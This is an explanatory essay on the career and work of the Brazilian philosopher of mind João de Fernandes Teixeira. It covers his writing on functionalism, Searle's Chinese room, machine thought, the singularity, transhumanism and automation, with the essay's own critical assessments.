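# João de Fernandes Teixeira: career and work of a Brazilian philosopher of mind

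## Training and university career

João de Fernandes Teixeira trained in São Paulo, Campinas and Essex, did postdoctoral work in the United States with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and became a full professor at the Federal University of São Carlos (UFSCar), in the state of São Paulo. He writes mainly in Portuguese, often for students and general readers. His first book, published in 1990, was a short introduction to artificial intelligence.

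Philosophy of mind studies what minds are and how they relate to bodies and brains. Its central question, known as the mind-brain problem, is how mental states such as beliefs and pains relate to states of the brain. In *O que é inteligência artificial*, Teixeira (2017) sketches the two traditional answers. Materialists hold that mental states are only manifestations of brain activity, while dualists take them as signs of something immaterial, such as a soul. Philosophers now work on the problem alongside cognitive science, the joint study of thinking by psychology, computing, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy. In *Epistemologia e Cognição*, a collection to which Teixeira contributed, Abrantes lists perception, reasoning, problem solving, learning and memory among the processes this research covers.

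Functionalism, inspired by computers, offered another answer to the problem. It defines a mental state by what it does, so things made of different materials could share the same mental state. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing and a wish for it to stop. Teixeira (1991), in *Robots, intencionalidade e inteligência artificial*, explains that functionalists care only about the network of relations among inputs, internal states and behaviour. An old valve computer could implement that network as well as a human body could.

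Teixeira's own position is close to this but more cautious. In *Como ler a filosofia da mente*, a 2009 interview with Jorge that shares its title with one of Teixeira's books, he called himself a non-reductive materialist. He held that minds need matter, but that nobody can fully explain them as brain states. He compared the mind to chess, whose rules and strategies do not reduce to the chemistry of the board and pieces, though there would be no game without some material to represent them. He thought the functionalists of the 1970s had taken this too far, since on their view his notebook computer might acquire a mind if it had the right software. He also disliked the opposite tendency in neuroscience to suppose that only creatures with brains like ours can think, which he compared to supposing that only birds can fly.

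The chess comparison makes the position easy to grasp, but it does not explain how matter comes to have a mind, which is the hardest part of the problem. Chess has rules because players with minds agree on them. Teixeira did not claim to have solved this problem. In the same interview, he told Jorge that brain imaging would continue to miss qualia, the felt qualities of experience, since a scanner may show the same region active in two people who think of yellow but not whose yellow is more intense.

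### Degrees and the years at Marília

The fullest dated record of Teixeira's career is in Camargo's (2014) review of his book *O cérebro e o robô*. Teixeira earned his first degree in philosophy at the Universidade de São Paulo (USP) in 1977 and a master's in logic and philosophy of science at the Universidade Estadual de Campinas (Unicamp) in 1982. He told Jorge that he became interested in cognitive science and philosophy of mind while studying for his master's. He taught at the Marília campus of the Universidade Estadual Paulista (UNESP) from 1982 to 1991.

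Teixeira earned his doctorate from the University of Essex and lived in England for four years while he worked on it. He says the subject was philosophy and cognitive science, and that his 1990 introduction to AI was the first book he wrote after returning home. Camargo gives no year for the degree, but it must fall between Teixeira's 1982 master's and the 1990 book, so his years in England fell during his appointment at Marília.

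### Purposes, causes and intentions

Before he wrote about computers, Teixeira was interested in explaining behaviour by its purpose, the subject of two early papers in the journal *Trans/Form/Ação*, both signed from Marília.

*Teleology* (Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira, 1983) reviewed the philosopher Andrew Woodfield's 1976 book of the same title. Teleology is the study of purposes, and Woodfield asked what makes a sentence such as "the man ran in order to catch the train" true. Some earlier theorists had looked only at outward behaviour. R. Braithwaite, for example, held that behaviour has a purpose if it can reach the same end by different routes when circumstances change. Woodfield answered such theories with counterexamples. A fish thrashing in a net is trying to escape, though it never does. A swinging pendulum tends towards its point of rest but has no purpose.

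Woodfield himself explains purpose by the agent's desires and beliefs. On his analysis, Pedro took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu if he took it because he wanted to cure the flu and believed that the antibiotic would help. (Antibiotics don't work against flu, but the belief need not be true.) The three reviewers accepted this analysis but thought it did not go far enough, because the notions of desire and belief may be as puzzling as the notion they are supposed to explain.

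The reviewers disagreed with Woodfield over biological functions. On the usual evolutionary view, circulating the blood is the heart's function because it helps the organism survive and reproduce. Woodfield rejected this view mainly because of one imaginary case, a mechanism that dulls pain during a fatal heart attack. Such a mechanism would seem to have a function, yet it would not help anyone survive. He proposed instead that a function is whatever does the organism good. The reviewers found the imaginary case doubtful and the new definition worse. They wrote that it brings a value judgement into biology and counts too many things as functions. Their example was the sound of the heart, which does people good because doctors use it to diagnose disease, though nobody thinks making it is a function of the heart.

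That last example proves less than Quilici Gonzales and colleagues supposed. A diagnosis also helps the patient survive, so making heart sounds would count as a function on the evolutionary view too, at least as they worded it. Excluding the sounds requires a historical condition, for instance that hearts exist today because they pumped blood in the past. Their other objection is stronger. To explain why organs exist, Woodfield narrows "good" to survival and reproduction, which leaves his theory hardly different from the one he rejected. They still recommended the book warmly, but warned that its minute detail made it rather painful to read.

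Five years later Teixeira returned to the subject alone and in English. *A framework to understand human action* (Teixeira, 1988) compares two ways of explaining what people do. The first comes from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by deducing a statement of it from general laws and statements of the surrounding conditions. Explanation and prediction are then the same operation, performed after the event or before it. Applied to human beings, the model treats motives and intentions as causes like any others.

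The second way comes from the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright, who explained action with a "practical syllogism", a piece of reasoning that ends in a deed:

- A person intends to bring about a certain end.
- The person believes that this end is out of reach unless he or she does a certain thing.
- Therefore the person sets about doing it.

Von Wright denied that the intention causes the action. A cause and its effect must be logically independent, so that one can establish each without the other. He argued that nobody can verify the premises of a practical syllogism independently of its conclusion, so the tie between them is logical. He conceded that people change their minds or meet obstacles, which is why the syllogism explains an action only after it has happened.

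Teixeira objects to both models by pointing to what he calls anomalies, actions that one had reason to expect but that did not take place. For example, someone intends to open the door and leave the room but does not open it. A follower of Hempel will look for some interfering factor but must still explain why the intention lost its force. A follower of von Wright can reconstruct the reasoning behind actions that occurred but can say little about one that did not. Von Wright's model also has difficulty with habit, because if each action comes from its own intention, it is unclear why people keep forming the same intentions day after day.

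Teixeira's remedy is to join the models in three steps. First, one treats intentions as causes and uses general laws to work out what the person should do next, so that any departure from the pattern is visible. The second step, which Teixeira calls retroduction, is to reason backwards from the surprising action to hypotheses that would account for it. He compares this to the puzzle of a traveller with a river to the left, mountains to the right and a canyon ahead. Finally, the new hypotheses become premises in a deduction of Hempel's type. In the case of the door, one expects the man to leave, sees him stay, guesses that a new intention has replaced the old one (perhaps he has remembered a telephone call he must make), and deduces from that intention that he will stay. On this view, a different intention causes the anomalous action, so causation has not failed. This approach requires Teixeira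 to give up Hempel's equation of explaining with predicting.

Teixeira counted it an advantage that several incompatible sets of hypotheses can account for one anomaly. This is also the least finished part of his scheme. Explaining why the man stayed requires a way to choose among the candidates, but Teixeira gave none in the paper and left the logic of retroduction to a further article. He was clearer about the dispute itself, in which he wanted to keep the everyday vocabulary of wanting and believing, and to keep it open to causal explanation. He later tried to strike much the same balance between mind and brain.

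### São Carlos, Tufts and Daniel Dennett

Camargo dates Teixeira's move to UFSCar to 1992. By the time of the 2009 interview, Teixeira was a full professor there and a member of the graduate programme in philosophy.

He then went to the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, near Boston, to work under Dennett. He already knew some of Dennett's writing, since the 1988 paper cites Dennett's 1969 book *Content and Consciousness* on a weakness of behaviourist psychology, that an experimenter can predict how fast an animal learns a maze without being able to say what it has learned.

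Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who spent most of his career at Tufts and drew closely on computing, psychology and evolutionary biology in his account of the mind. Bragato (2024), in *Teoria dos sistemas intencionais*, sets out one of Dennett's best-known ideas, the three stances an observer can take towards a thing. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the thing's behaviour from its material make-up. The design stance bases the prediction on what the thing is built to do. The intentional stance credits it with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act sensibly on them, as people do when they play against a chess computer. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. Woodfield had suggested, in the book that Teixeira helped to review, that crediting a thermostat with a purpose means projecting its builder's purpose onto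 it.

Dennett's other famous proposal is the Multiple Drafts Model of consciousness (1991), which an abstract on PhilPeople ranks among the renowned theories of the subject. According to the model, many processes work in parallel in the brain, and none of their results is the final version. There is no single place in the brain where experience comes together for an inner spectator.

Accounts of Teixeira's postdoctoral stay give different dates. Camargo lists a single postdoctoral period, in 1998. The bookseller's note in Alibris' *Joao Teixeira* lists him as a visiting fellow under Dennett in both 1995 and 1998. Teixeira told Jorge only that the postdoctoral work came ten years after his doctorate. The accounts would agree if the others left out a 1995 visit, but 1998 is the only year in both dated accounts.

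Teixeira examined the computational view of the mind critically. In *Computational Complexity and Philosophical Dualism*, a paper for the 20th World Congress of Philosophy, he argued that functionalism and materialism cannot both be true. He started from an argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argued that human minds are not computers because human beings can see that this sentence is true.

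Teixeira added a physical limit, which is that no signal inside a machine can travel faster than light. Some problems that a program could solve in principle might therefore take any machine as long as the age of the universe. He conjectured that some sentences that seem unprovable could in fact be proved, but might take this long. By this argument, if mathematicians can immediately see that even one of these sentences is true, their brains cannot be both purely physical and running a program, because they would have exceeded a limit that applies to every physical system.

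The conclusion depends on the conjecture, which has little support. Teixeira gave no example of such a sentence and relied on the absence of counterexamples. He also did not keep to the strict opposition permanently. By 2009 he had told Jorge that a new functionalism, arising from robotics and neuroscience together, offered a new way to be a non-reductive materialist.

He held several other posts alongside the chair. Camargo records that he was a member of the cognitive science group at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. Jorge describes him as a researcher of the CNPq, Brazil's national research council, and a guest professor in the graduate programme in intelligence technologies and digital design at the Pontifícia Universidade Católica de São Paulo (PUC-SP).

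Teixeira still listed UFSCar as his affiliation in 2020, although this does not establish whether he was still teaching there. In *A Filosofia da Mente no Século XXI* (Teixeira, 2020), he proposed to approach the mind-brain problem with the tools of cognitive science and psychology, and to concentrate on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, wishes and feelings. He valued folk psychology for its robustness and its "paraconsistency", meaning that it can tolerate contradictions without breaking down.

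### Main books

Journal papers make up the smaller part of Teixeira's output. PhilArchive lists six, from 1983 to 2020, but omits his 2020 article on folk psychology. He published books faster, and told Jorge that *Como ler a filosofia da mente* was already his ninth book.

The table uses the publication details in Jorge and Camargo and the catalogue record and preface in Teixeira. Two entries show the year of a later edition. Three other titles were in circulation by 2017: *Inteligência artificial: uma odisseia da mente* and *Filosofia do cérebro*, both from Paulus, and *O que é filosofia da mente*, from Editora Fi.

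| Year | Title | English meaning | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | *O que é inteligência artificial* | What Is Artificial Intelligence | Brasiliense; second edition, Editora Fi, 2017 |
| 2004 | *Filosofia e ciência cognitiva* | Philosophy and Cognitive Science | Vozes |
| 2005 | *Filosofia da mente: neurociência, cognição e comportamento* | Philosophy of Mind: Neuroscience, Cognition and Behaviour | Claraluz |
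| 2006 (second edition) | *Filosofia da mente e inteligência artificial* | Philosophy of Mind and Artificial Intelligence | Edições CLE-Unicamp |
| 2008 (third edition) | *Mente, cérebro e cognição* | Mind, Brain and Cognition | Vozes |
| 2008 | *Como ler a filosofia da mente* | How to Read the Philosophy of Mind | Paulus |
| 2015 | *O cérebro e o robô* | The Brain and the Robot | Paulus |

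## The 1990 introduction to AI and the question of machine thought

*O que é inteligência artificial* came out in 1990 in Primeiros Passos ("First Steps"), a series of short introductions. In his preface to the second edition, Teixeira recalls that hardly anyone in Brazil had heard of AI then, and that no book there looked at it from a humanist and philosophical point of view. He wrote for young readers, especially students of philosophy and computer science, and avoided technical terms. The second edition has sixty pages. Some of its wording is clearly later than 1990, such as a reference to the Czech Republic, but Teixeira found in 2017 that the questions had not changed much.

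He still saw AI as a threat to the human monopoly on intelligence. If a physical device ever matched or surpassed humans, he wrote, people would have to find something other than intelligence and consciousness to make them special, or accept their insignificance.

### What counts as AI

Teixeira counts a machine as AI only if it performs its task in much the way a human being does, so that building it teaches us something about the mind. He therefore excludes telephones and washing machines, though their tasks call for some intelligence, and pocket calculators, though they do sums. The likeness need only be approximate. A program can model reasoning or seeing without copying a brain, just as a car reproduces our ability to get about without having legs. Much of present-day AI would not meet this definition, since engineers mostly judge a system by its results.

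Teixeira's history of the subject starts with legends such as the Golem of Prague, an artificial man who rebelled against the rabbi who made him. The philosophical debate begins with Descartes, who argued that an automaton with a mouth and vocal cords could at most repeat words like a parrot, because it would have no thoughts behind them. A century later, La Mettrie replied that thought and speech require only a sufficiently complex organism, not an immaterial soul. He expected a new Prometheus to build a mechanical man who could talk.

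Teixeira dates the birth of AI to the Hixon Symposium of 1948, where psychologists, neurophysiologists and engineers compared the brain's network of cells with a computer's circuits. Camargo uses the more common date of 1956, when the Dartmouth conference gave the field its name.

Two early programs, the Logic Theorist and ELIZA, stand out in Teixeira's account. The Logic Theorist, from the 1950s, worked out proofs of mathematical theorems instead of retrieving stored ones, and its makers believed it solved problems as people do. ELIZA, from the 1960s, took apart the sentence a person typed and built a reply from a script. With a script called DOCTOR, it imitated a psychoanalyst meeting a patient for the first time. Teixeira found the imitation very convincing but left open whether ELIZA was a genuine artificial psychoanalyst. By his own definition, it should hardly count as AI, because an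 analyst does not think by rearranging a patient's words.

### From Turing's machine to the mind

Teixeira explains how a machine could think by describing an imaginary device that the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s. It has a paper tape divided into squares and a marker that can read, print or erase a symbol. To add 2 and 3, one writes two strokes, a plus sign and three more strokes. The machine replaces the plus sign with a stroke, then goes to one end of the row and erases a stroke, leaving five.

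Mathematicians call such a list of instructions an effective procedure, a finite series of unambiguous steps that guarantees a result. According to Teixeira, Turing demonstrated that a machine can carry out any effective procedure. Strictly, this is a thesis and not a theorem, because "effective procedure" is an informal notion, but few people dispute it.

Real computers use only 0 and 1, which correspond to the two positions of a switch. This restricts them very little. Eight yes-or-no questions that each halve a list of 256 letters, numerals and other characters will pick out any one of them, so a string of eight 0s and 1s can stand for it. Switches can also do logic. A circuit for "and" lights its lamp only if both switches are closed, just as "the sun is shining and the afternoon is beautiful" is true only if both halves are true.

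Teixeira thought that computers gave philosophers a new way to picture the relation between mind and body. Dualists have trouble explaining how an immaterial thought could move an arm. Some proposed that mind and body run side by side, like two clocks that God wound up at the same moment. A program and the machine that runs it also stay in step, but explaining this does not require God. The same program can run on different machines, so it needs some hardware but does not reduce to any particular hardware. Teixeira suggested that mental states relate to the brain in this way. He drew the functionalist conclusion that intelligence does not depend on living matter.

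He admitted that the analogy does not settle what mental states are made of. It is also weak because dualists and materialists disagree about whether "being in pain" describes what neurons are doing, in the way that "running the program" describes what a machine's parts are doing. That description is why a program's steps match its machine's activity.

### The Chinese room

In the book, the most serious difficulty for AI is meaning. A program translating the Portuguese word *linha* must choose between a railway line and a sewing thread, which people do from context. The programs Teixeira knew used little beyond grammar, and "green ideas sleep furiously" is perfectly grammatical but meaningless. Today's language models handle words like *linha* routinely. In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle raised a different question, whether a program that gives all the right answers understands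 anything.

Searle's target was a group of programs by Roger Schank of Yale University that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a sandwich in a restaurant and leaves without paying because the bread is stale. Schank held that a program able to answer questions about this understood the story. Searle proposed to test any such theory by asking what would happen if one's own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. Teixeira's version of the test goes as follows:

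1. A woman who knows only Portuguese sits locked in a room with two small hatches. She has a text in Chinese and a table of rules, in Portuguese, for turning Chinese sentences into new ones.
2. From time to time someone passes in more Chinese text. She applies the rules and produces a third text.
3. Though she does not know it, the first text is a story, the later ones are questions about it, and her own sentences are the answers.
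4. With practice she handles the rules so well that an observer outside would say she understands Chinese.
5. She still does not understand a word of it.
6. A computer running a story program does just what she does, so it understands nothing either.

According to Searle, the program lacks intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about things in the world. He considered intentionality a biological capacity of the brain, comparable to digestion.

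Carvalho (2021) points out that Searle attacks only "strong AI", the claim that a digital computer can have a mind. Searle does not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for understanding the human mind. In the conclusion of his book, Teixeira says that the true spirit of AI research is to learn about our own minds, an aim the Chinese room argument does not challenge. *Uma resposta funcionalista ao Argumento do Quarto Chinês de Searle* (2010) goes further and dismisses the question of machine understanding as a false dilemma, irrelevant to AI research. It uses a Portuguese translation of Searle's paper from a 1996 volume that Teixeira edited.

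In the 1990 book, Teixeira collected several replies to Searle. One is that we judge whether other people understand something by what they say and do, and a programmer could make a machine say that it understands. Another is that much of our own thinking is as mechanical as a computer's, and we cannot learn how the brain works by looking inward. Teixeira also complained that Searle traces intentionality to the chemistry of the brain without explaining how chemistry could produce it.

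That complaint is fair, but the other replies do not account for the woman in the room. She does not have to inspect her brain to know that she understands the Portuguese rules and not the Chinese story. A better-known reply, which Teixeira does not discuss in the book, is that she is only part of a system that may understand Chinese even if she does not. Searle answered that she could memorize the rules and would then be the whole system, still without understanding Chinese.

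Teixeira reached no verdict on whether machines can think. He wrote that if meaning requires the long evolutionary history of living things, AI's theorists may have to abandon their programme, since perhaps nobody can recreate that history in a laboratory. He nevertheless chose optimism in his conclusion, predicting that models inspired by biology would bring a theoretical revolution.

### A robot that cannot say where it is

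Teixeira took a firmer position in a talk in October 1990, published the following year. He accepted Searle's criticism as far as it concerned functionalist models of the mind, and added difficulties of his own. He imagined a robot whose central processor must work out, without prior programming, which of its internal states come from the outside world.

Teixeira argued that if engineers gave the robot artificial memories, as in the film *Blade Runner*, it could answer questions about its past but could not tell a memory from something it merely imagined. Nor could it tell seeing from hallucinating. Brain surgery might make a blindfolded patient hallucinate exactly the landscape in front of her, and the robot could not distinguish such a hallucination from sight. Finally, he doubted that the robot could think "I am here". One can think about London from anywhere, but "I am here" picks out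 London only if the thinker is in London. The sentence could appear in the robot's program without conveying anything about where the robot was.

Teixeira's examples of memory and vision prove less than he wanted. He says that human memories differ because they keep a causal link with past events, but a robot's recording of yesterday has such a link too. An engineer could also have the robot label each state by the channel it came through. Teixeira excludes this as prior programming, but humans too are born with brains that evolution has organised. "I am here" is a harder case, because no description stored inside the robot can determine its position. That is a reason to give the machine a body and surroundings, which engineers can do.

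Teixeira did not think AI was impossible, and he wrote that he did not share Searle's views. He put his hopes in connectionism, which models the mind on networks of simple units resembling neurons. Today's language models descend from this approach. But connectionism does not obviously escape Searle's Chinese room argument. A connectionist network normally runs as a program on an ordinary computer, and a person could do its arithmetic by hand without understanding the result.

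### Later replies to Searle

In chapter 4 of *O cérebro e o robô* (2015), which Camargo summarises, Teixeira returned to Searle's claim that intentionality requires a living brain, and asked what life is. He agreed with Dennett that life is computable because of the binary character of DNA, so someone could in principle build a replica of the brain. He asked why the replica should have no intentional states, but conceded that Searle does not rule them out and only thinks we are still very far from replicating living matter.

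DNA has four letters, not two, but this matters little because a computer can encode four as easily as two. The word "computable" is a bigger problem because it is ambiguous. It could mean that a computer can simulate a brain, in which case Searle can answer that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. It could also mean that engineers could build a physical brain with the same powers, which Searle already accepts.

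Teixeira then turned to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from the ways people use them, not from mental states attached to them. Teixeira inferred that the occupant of the room could not produce meaningful symbols, because her language is private. He therefore called Searle's argument redundant. If meaning depends on shared use, one can explain why the room produces none without mentioning consciousness or biology.

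Teixeira's criticism that Searle's argument is redundant is weaker than a claim that it is wrong. He accepts Searle's conclusion that the woman in the room does not understand Chinese, but discards Searle's reason for it. His account also helps the case for AI, because it allows that a machine that took a full part in human conversation and activity might mean what it said.

The word "private" is also a problem for the reply. For Wittgenstein, a private language is one that only its speaker could understand, but Chinese speakers outside the room can read the woman's answers and ask her more questions. If this counts as use, as it seems to, her symbols do have meaning and Teixeira's diagnosis is mistaken. Searle could accept this, since he asks whether the woman understands the symbols, and readers outside can find meaning in them whether she does or not. *Argumento da Sala Chinesa revisitado*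 (2025), which reconsiders the room in light of generative AI, explains his view by saying that the machine only mentions language, and that to use it a speaker must know how to refer to the external world.

Camargo reports that Teixeira himself doubted whether an opponent of AI would accept the reply drawn from Wittgenstein. Teixeira was probably right, because anyone who thinks that meaning requires a conscious mind will reject the reply's first premise.

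Six years later, Teixeira (2021) tried another approach in *Uma nota sobre o argumento do quarto chinês de John Searle*. He begins with an objection by the philosopher David Chalmers that he considers among the most convincing. Searle treats a program as pure syntax, a set of formal rules without meaning. Chalmers replies that the program may be abstract, but a machine running it is a physical process with causal powers. In Teixeira's simplified version, Searle criticises a recipe as if it were the cake. This is a good objection to anyone who concludes that computers cannot understand simply because programs are formal, but it does not show that a running computer has the particular causal powers that understanding requires.

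Teixeira's own new reply to the Chinese room argument grants Searle's view that consciousness depends on living matter. At the University of Reading, Kevin Warwick had grown cultures of up to 100,000 neurons from rat foetuses and used them to control the movements of a small robot. Teixeira imagined growing human neurons in the same way until they formed a whole brain, then putting that brain in the Chinese room as its occupant. He claimed that Searle's argument would then collapse, even if his view of consciousness were correct.

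This does not follow. In the story, the woman in the room has a living human brain, yet following the rules does not give her an understanding of Chinese. A cultured brain that followed the same rules would not understand Chinese that way either. If it learned Chinese in some other way, its understanding would come from its neurons rather than the program. Teixeira's example makes it plausible that a partly artificial creature could think, but Searle had never denied that.

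### How much the material matters

These replies depend on how much a mind's material matters, and Teixeira's view of this changed. In the 1990 book, he held that it hardly mattered. By 2009 he was telling Jorge that nobody could keep ignoring the brain's role in producing the mind. He said robotics had shown that intelligent behaviour needs specific kinds of device, but also that it does not require a human brain.

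His comparison of the mind with chess does not capture this middle position. People can play chess with pieces of wood, ivory or plastic, so if minds were like chess, almost any material would do, as the functionalists believed. Teixeira (2017), in *Kant no século XXI*, uses the same comparison, almost word for word, to explain functionalism. To distinguish his own view from functionalism, he needed to say which properties of a material matter and why. The "new functionalism" he mentioned to Jorge was a hope that research in robotics and neuroscience would show this.

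### Kant and folk psychology

*Kant no século XXI* is a short rereading of Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) in light of present-day science. Kant held that we know the world only as our senses and understanding arrange it, in space, time and chains of cause and effect, and never as it is in itself. Teixeira calls Kant one of the grandfathers of cognitive science. He compares Kant's "transcendental subject", the universal rules that organise anyone's experience, to an operating system such as Windows or Android that can run on many devices. For this reason he considers functionalism the modern view closest to Kant's.

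Friedrich Jacobi, a contemporary of Kant, objected that if we know nothing about things in themselves, we cannot say that they cause what we perceive. Teixeira answers with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about a two-dimensional world. If a tree crossed that world, a flat creature would see a circle and some irregular shapes. It would be perceiving the tree incompletely, and we would not need a second, hidden object to explain the shapes. The answer is ingenious, but it makes things in themselves partly knowable, which Kant denied.

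Teixeira applies Kant's limit to the mind as well. We know our own minds only as they appear to us, and we cannot step outside them to see how they relate to the brain. A neuroscientist who matches a brain scan with what a person reports therefore compares one representation with another. Even a reliable match would not prove a causal link. Teixeira says that to show that a brain region produces arithmetic, one would have to stimulate it and see the person start doing sums involuntarily.

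His remarks on machines in the same book are hard to reconcile. In one passage, a humanoid robot that everyone has long taken for a person slips in the bath and cracks its skull, revealing wires and chips. Teixeira thinks it more reasonable to say that the robot had mental states all along than that it never did. Elsewhere he argues that no self could arise in a robot that merely stores information, because a memory's being *mine* is not a physical or formal property, so no one could program it. But the robot in the bath would have spoken of its memories as its own. Teixeira does not explain why behaviour should be good evidence of a mind but not of a self.

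In his 2020 article, Teixeira traced the mind-brain problem to folk psychology. People ordinarily think of the mind as private and without physical effects, yet they also believe it causes their ulcers. Because they never perceive the brain processes behind their thoughts, the mind seems independent of the body and even immortal.

In 1949, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had hoped to dissolve the mind-brain problem by treating the idea of the mind as a disease of language. Eliminative materialists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland want to discard folk psychology altogether. Teixeira thought both attempts must fail because folk psychology is too useful to give up. He proposed that cognitive scientists study the problem as verbal behaviour and ask when and in what circumstances people raise it. He compared philosophers who take the problem at face value to a psychiatrist who talks to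 a patient's demons instead of finding out when the patient hallucinates them.

The comparison assumes too much. A psychiatrist can ignore the demons because they do not exist, but pains do exist, and explaining why people ask whether pain is a brain state would not tell them whether it is one. Teixeira himself was undecided, writing in the same article both that cognitive science should provide the key to solving the problem and that people would do better to live with it peacefully than to be obsessed with solving it.

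## Later books on robots, transhumanism and automation

From 2010 onwards, Teixeira wrote less about whether machines can think and more about how people will live with them, setting out his views in three books (2010, 2015 and 2018). Over that time he lost much of his hope that citizens could steer technology, though he also came to doubt that it would work as well as its promoters promised.

### Cyborgs and "parabiosis"

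*A mente pós-evolutiva* ("The Post-Evolutionary Mind", Vozes, 2010) is a collection of essays. In a review for the journal *Teccogs*, the semiotician Winfried Nöth lists its topics as copies of the mind, chips implanted in the body, humanoid robots, and "paramachines" that attach to a person to make a cyborg. Later chapters deal with qualia, language, and philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings that behave as we do but have no experience.

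Teixeira's main new term is "parabiosis", which biologists use for joining two living animals so that they share a bloodstream. He uses it for humans' association with "forms of dry life", meaning machines. He calls the coming world post-evolutionary because he thinks the human body and brain can evolve no further and that this forces the species into the association.

Nöth objects that the word "post-evolutionary" contradicts the book's theme, because machines evolve too, and ever faster, which is why people speak of "generations" and "families" of computers. He considers it anthropocentric to ignore this. He follows Lucia Santaella, whose 2003 book on posthuman culture Teixeira did not cite, in describing the evolution of machines as the evolution of the human brain outside the skull.

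This is mostly an objection to the word, since Teixeira was speaking of human bodies and brains. Nöth's alternative is hardly less anthropocentric, because it treats machines as an outgrowth of ourselves. A more serious problem is Teixeira's premise that human evolution has reached its end. Natural selection continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children people have. Teixeira (2018), in *O pesadelo de Descartes* ("Descartes' Nightmare"), himself wrote that medicine had reversed the direction of evolution by saving people who would once have died young, which would mean that evolution has not stopped.

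### The singularity

*O cérebro e o robô* (2015) pays more attention to ethics. Camargo reports that Teixeira traces the idea of the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours, from the science fiction of Vernor Vinge to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected it around 2045. Kurzweil relied on Moore's law, according to which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months. He thought this growth would produce intelligence and consciousness once it passed some threshold.

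Teixeira asked whether a machine could match human intelligence without being conscious. He also pointed out that nobody yet knows how the mind relates to the brain, and that Searle's Chinese room raises a problem about meaning. Camargo added a technical doubt about the singularity, noting that some scientists expected transistors to reach their smallest possible size by about 2020, in which case it would need a material other than silicon.

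Teixeira doubted whether a machine could have a mind like ours, but by 2018 he seems to have accepted that this had little bearing on what a machine could do. He wrote that AI researchers now separated intelligence from consciousness, and that consciousness might even slow a machine down. A person adding 262 and 84 has to bring the numbers to mind, while a calculator just follows its instructions. In the same book he described the internet and its users as a "global connectome", after the web of connections in a brain, and said it was becoming far more intelligent than human beings. This is close to the singularity he had doubted three years earlier.

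Teixeira thought it outdated to say that computers do only what their programmers tell them, since some machines learn from their mistakes. Camargo challenged this too, replying that the programmer sets the basic states and merely cannot foresee all their combinations, so the machine never goes beyond its program. That is true of the code, but nobody writes down the behaviour a learning program arrives at, and Teixeira's point is more useful to anyone who has to predict or answer for that behaviour.

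### Enhancement, long life and the brain in a laboratory

Teixeira's most practical proposal in *O cérebro e o robô* is that citizens should discuss certain technologies before they spread and intervene democratically in their course. He thought people had accepted new inventions passively, as something imposed on them. The technologies he had in mind were nanotechnology, genetic enhancement, drugs that improve memory and intelligence, and AI, which he believed had made the others possible. Camargo agreed with him. The difficulty, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a technology is easy to change while people know little about its effects, but hard to change by the time they know more.

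Teixeira asked whether everyone would have access to the improvements promised by transhumanism, the programme of improving human beings through technology, or only privileged groups. He also feared that these improvements would make human beings too uniform. Giving everybody the same enhancements would reduce inequality but make people more alike. He added that we must keep up with our own technology or become obsolete. If he is right, people may feel obliged to accept enhancement even if nobody forces them to.

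In 2018, Teixeira returned to the subject of longevity, distinguishing two Greek words for life, *zoe* for the life of an organism and *bios* for a life as someone experiences it. He complained that medicine extends *zoe* and neglects *bios*. He asked what use it is to live to 160 if one spends the last twenty years in bed. He called it irresponsible to prolong lives without providing for a dignified old age, and he defended assisted dying. He dismissed the idea of uploading a brain to the internet as a scientific parody of the soul leaving the body. His complaint is a good objection to medicine that merely prolongs frailty, but transhumanists could accept it, since they hope to lengthen the healthy years.

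In the last chapter of the 2015 book, Teixeira imagines a human brain grown in a laboratory, an example he used again in his 2021 reply to Searle. In the book, the brain is joined to an artificial body, and he asks whether it would be a person and whether it could have citizenship and civil rights. These questions need separate answers, because a brain that could suffer would have a claim to protection, as an infant does, whether or not it could vote or answer for its actions. Since Teixeira did not believe that only brains like ours can think, he would have to ask the same questions about a robot made of silicon.

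Camargo praised the book's clarity but wanted more philosophical depth on these ethical questions. That criticism is fair, because the book offers little help with how to weigh equal access against human variety. He also wanted accounts of machine intelligence that do not start from the division between mind and body, such as those from semiotics, the study of signs. *The brain and the robot* (2018), a critical review in *Ciências e Cognição* from the federal universities of Rio de Janeiro and Viçosa, discusses the book's implications for bioethics.

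### From Descartes to digital data

*O pesadelo de Descartes* is a history of automation and an argument about its limits. It begins with three dreams that René Descartes had in a single night and took as a call to reform science and philosophy. The book wrongly dates the dreams to 10 November 1649 instead of 1619, and the atomic bombing of Japan to 1944 instead of 1945.

Teixeira finds several links between Descartes and the computer. Descartes' coordinates locate a point with a pair of numbers, as a screen locates each pixel. Descartes advised investigators to divide a difficulty into parts and begin with the simplest, much as programmers divide a task into routines. He also pictured the world as a great clock, and Teixeira sees the clock's separate ticks as precursors of the computer's 0s and 1s. Teixeira presents Turing's machine as the completion of Descartes' project.

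The link through coordinates is the strongest. The clock only resembles the computer, whose binary code owes more to Leibniz's arithmetic and George Boole's logic. Automation is also older than Descartes' philosophy. One of Teixeira's own examples is a stocking-knitting machine from the late sixteenth century, which Elizabeth I rejected because she feared it would cause unemployment.

### Neither for nor against technology

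Teixeira refused to declare himself for or against technology. He thought both camps argued from a disguised religion. Scholars in the humanities who attack technology, he wrote, secretly regard the human species as sacred, while the young talents of Silicon Valley have transferred their hope of salvation to machines. He disagreed with the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who tied technology directly to the horrors of Nazism. But he also rejected the view that a technology is good or bad depending only on how it is used, because researchers can now reflect on the ethical and political consequences of what they are developing.

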